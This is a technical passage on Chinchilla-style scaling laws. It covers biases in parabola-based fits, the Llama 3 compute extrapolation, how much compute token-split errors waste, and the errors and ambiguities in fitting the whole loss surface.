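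A constant offset leaves the exponent unchanged for the same reason that asymmetry does. The grid is in the same position relative to the valley at every budget, so every fitted minimum moves by the same factor.

Drift changes the fitted exponent. On a symmetric surface with α = β = 0.31 and a ±2× grid, the fitted minima are exact at the lowest budget and about 4% too high at the highest, so the fitted line has an exponent of about 0.504 instead of 0.5. The error reaches 6% at 10²⁴ FLOPs and grows by about one percentage point with each tenfold increase in compute beyond that. On the more asymmetric surface, drift with the same grid produces an error of 35%.

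Noise is another reason to avoid very narrow grids. At 10²¹ FLOPs on the Chinchilla surface, the loss at the edges of a ±2× grid is only about 0.015 above the minimum. Czech and colleagues estimate that real measurements scatter by 0.01 to 0.05, enough to hide this difference. At the edges of a ±8× grid, the difference is about 0.14. Box and Draper analysed this trade-off between bias and noise, but here the right centre for the grid is also unknown.

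### The Llama 3 budget

Meta used Approach 2 to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training runs at budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOPs, with a parabola fitted at each budget. Meta extended the line through the parabolas' minima to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, 3,800 times the largest test budget. The predicted optimum was a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta trained one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

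Such a long extrapolation is very sensitive to the exponent. Meta's paper prints the power law as 0.29 × C^0.53, which gives 10.5 trillion tokens at the final budget. Czech and colleagues refitted the data and got an exponent of 0.5368, which gives 15.6 trillion in the same equation, so rounding the exponent to two decimal places lowers the estimate by a third.

Czech and colleagues read the individual measurements off Meta's published chart and compared Approach 2 with a fit of the whole loss formula. At the final budget, Approach 2 recommended about 60% more tokens than the full fit. If the two methods agreed in the middle of the tested budgets, a difference of 0.04 between their exponents would be enough to produce this gap.

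They measured the cost as the share of the budget that Meta could have saved by reaching the same loss with the best split. It came to 6.5%, or $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. The percentage is more useful than the dollar figure, which seems too low because it implies that each GPU performs about 980 trillion operations per second, whereas Meta reports 380 to 430 trillion. At 400 trillion and the same price of $2 per GPU-hour, 6.5% of the budget would be about $3.4 million.

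Both figures rely on the fitted surface being accurate. Nobody has trained the alternative model, which would have roughly 600 billion parameters and be trained on 10 trillion tokens, so the 60% is a difference between two extrapolations.

The biases described above also explain little of it. Czech and colleagues generated artificial data from the fitted Llama 3 surface, which is nearly symmetric, and let a ±2× grid drift to three times the optimum. Approach 2 then wasted only 0.2% of the budget. They conclude that the real measurements had larger faults than the simulated ones.

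The results after removing suspect data support this. At each budget, Czech and colleagues dropped measurements that lay much further from the fitted minimum than the grid extended on the other side. They also dropped whole budgets where the parabola's curvature was not clearly different from zero because, as in the chemical experiments, the minimum of a nearly flat parabola is very uncertain. After this filtering, Approach 2 almost matched the surface they had fitted to the unfiltered Llama 3 data. On the original Chinchilla measurements, the same filters cut the estimated waste from 37.9% to 12.5%, which is still a considerable disagreement.

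### A large error at a small cost

A 60% error in the number of tokens wastes only 6.5% of the compute because the loss curve is flat at its minimum. The expansion above shows how flat. Choosing a split at a distance w from the optimum raises the loss by about K(α+β)w²/2. Near the optimal split, the loss falls by K for each unit increase in log C. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{share of compute wasted} \approx \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\,w^2$$

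Training on 60% too many tokens gives w a magnitude of log 1.6, or 0.47. If α + β is 0.6, the formula gives 6.6%. The table shows exact values for α = β = 0.3.

| Tokens relative to the optimum | Compute wasted |
|---|---|
| 1.05× | 0.07% |
| 1.2× | 1.0% |
| 1.6× | 6.4% |
| 2× | 13% |
| 4× | 43% |

The errors of a few percent that asymmetry causes on the Chinchilla surface therefore waste almost no compute. Gopher's model was about four times too large, which by this calculation wasted over 40% of its compute.

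Meta noticed that its curves flattened as the budget grew, and concluded that the final model's performance would be fairly robust to small changes in the split. That is true of the loss, because K shrinks as compute increases. But the loss also improves more slowly with extra compute, by the same factor, so a given percentage error still wastes as large a share of the compute, which costs more dollars at a larger budget.

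For the same reason, a small difference in loss can correspond to a larger difference in compute. In *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025), the best model size grew from about 2.5 million parameters at the smallest budget to 700 million at the largest, which implies that the optimal ratio fell from about 80 tokens per parameter to about 3. Always using 20 tokens per parameter still kept the loss within 1% of the fitted optimum. At a fixed budget, the number of tokens varies with the square root of this ratio, so the rule used half the optimal number of tokens at the smallest budget and about 2.4 times the optimal number at the largest. If α and β were both 0.3, that would waste 13% to 20% of the compute.

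These costs cover training only. If Meta did train on too many tokens, its model is also over a third smaller than the optimum, and so cheaper to run every time someone uses it.

### Fitting the whole surface

Approach 3 avoids parabolas by fitting E, A, B, α and β to all the training runs at once, then calculating the best split from the formula. It also predicts the loss for splits that are not optimal, which is why Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling* calls it the most widely applicable of the three approaches.

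Hoffmann and colleagues' own use of Approach 3 went wrong. It suggested 40 billion parameters for Gopher's budget, compared with about 67 billion from their Approach 1, which takes the lowest loss at each level of compute across many training curves. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 245 of the original measurements from the positions and colours of points on a chart, set aside five outliers and repeated the fit. For a model like Chinchilla, the new fit implied about 20 tokens per parameter, rather than the 70 or so implied by the published coefficients. The new figure matches the other two approaches and the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

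The original researchers confirmed the cause. They had averaged the fitting errors instead of adding them, and the smaller numbers made their optimisation program stop too early. This also made their estimates look far too precise. They reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent, which Besiroglu and colleagues calculate would have required about 600,000 training runs. The new estimate has a standard error of 0.018. At 10²⁶ FLOPs, it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. A developer who chose the geometric middle of that range would be wrong about the number of tokens by a factor of at most 1.8, which would waste about 10% of the compute.

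Czech and colleagues propose a more reliable way to do the fit. Once α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares can find their best values and the program has to search over two numbers instead of five. In simulations with noise, a drifting grid and the more asymmetric surface, the worst error in the model-size exponent was 716% for Approach 2, 44% for the standard version of Approach 3 and 34% for the new method. Even with a symmetric surface and centred grids, where Approach 2 has no bias, its estimates had about eight times the variance.

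All the simulated data came from the Chinchilla formula, however, which gives an advantage to methods that fit that formula. On real measurements, surface fits can disagree too:

| Fit to the Chinchilla measurements | α | β | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.46 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.51 |
| Czech and colleagues | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.57 |

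The last two fits use largely the same reconstructed data. Czech and colleagues used only runs below 10²¹ FLOPs and minimised squared errors, whereas Besiroglu and colleagues used a measure that gives less weight to outliers. If the two fits gave the same best model size at 10²¹ FLOPs, their estimates at Gopher's budget would differ by about 40%.

A better search cannot remove this ambiguity. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds the full range of surfaces that fit a data set almost equally well. On one artificial data set, it found two surfaces with fitting errors within 1% of the lowest possible. At 300 times the largest measured budget, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75. For four published data sets, including Llama 3's, estimates from surfaces that fitted at least as well as the standard method's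 answer differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that range came from imperfect optimisation, because the standard method had missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. These results concern the predicted loss at 20 tokens per parameter. The best split could be less uncertain, since it depends on how the two penalties compare, not on E.

The formula may also be wrong. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs grew. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the effects of model size and data interact. On one large set of runs, the old formula explained 99.5% of the variation and the new one 99.8%, but the old one's error was three times as large when extrapolating to larger models. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicted the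 loss of language models better than a simple power law, but failed on OpenCLIP, a family of models that match images with text. It attributes that failure to an invalid rule for estimating compute.

Runs at an intermediate budget would test any of these extrapolations. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had none between their small experiments and Chinchilla. For Llama 3, five models trained with 10²³ FLOPs each would together have used about 1.3% of the final budget and extended the tested range tenfold. The loss measurements would have had to be precise, because on the fitted Chinchilla loss surface, models a quarter or four times the optimal size have a loss only about 0.03 above the minimum at that budget.
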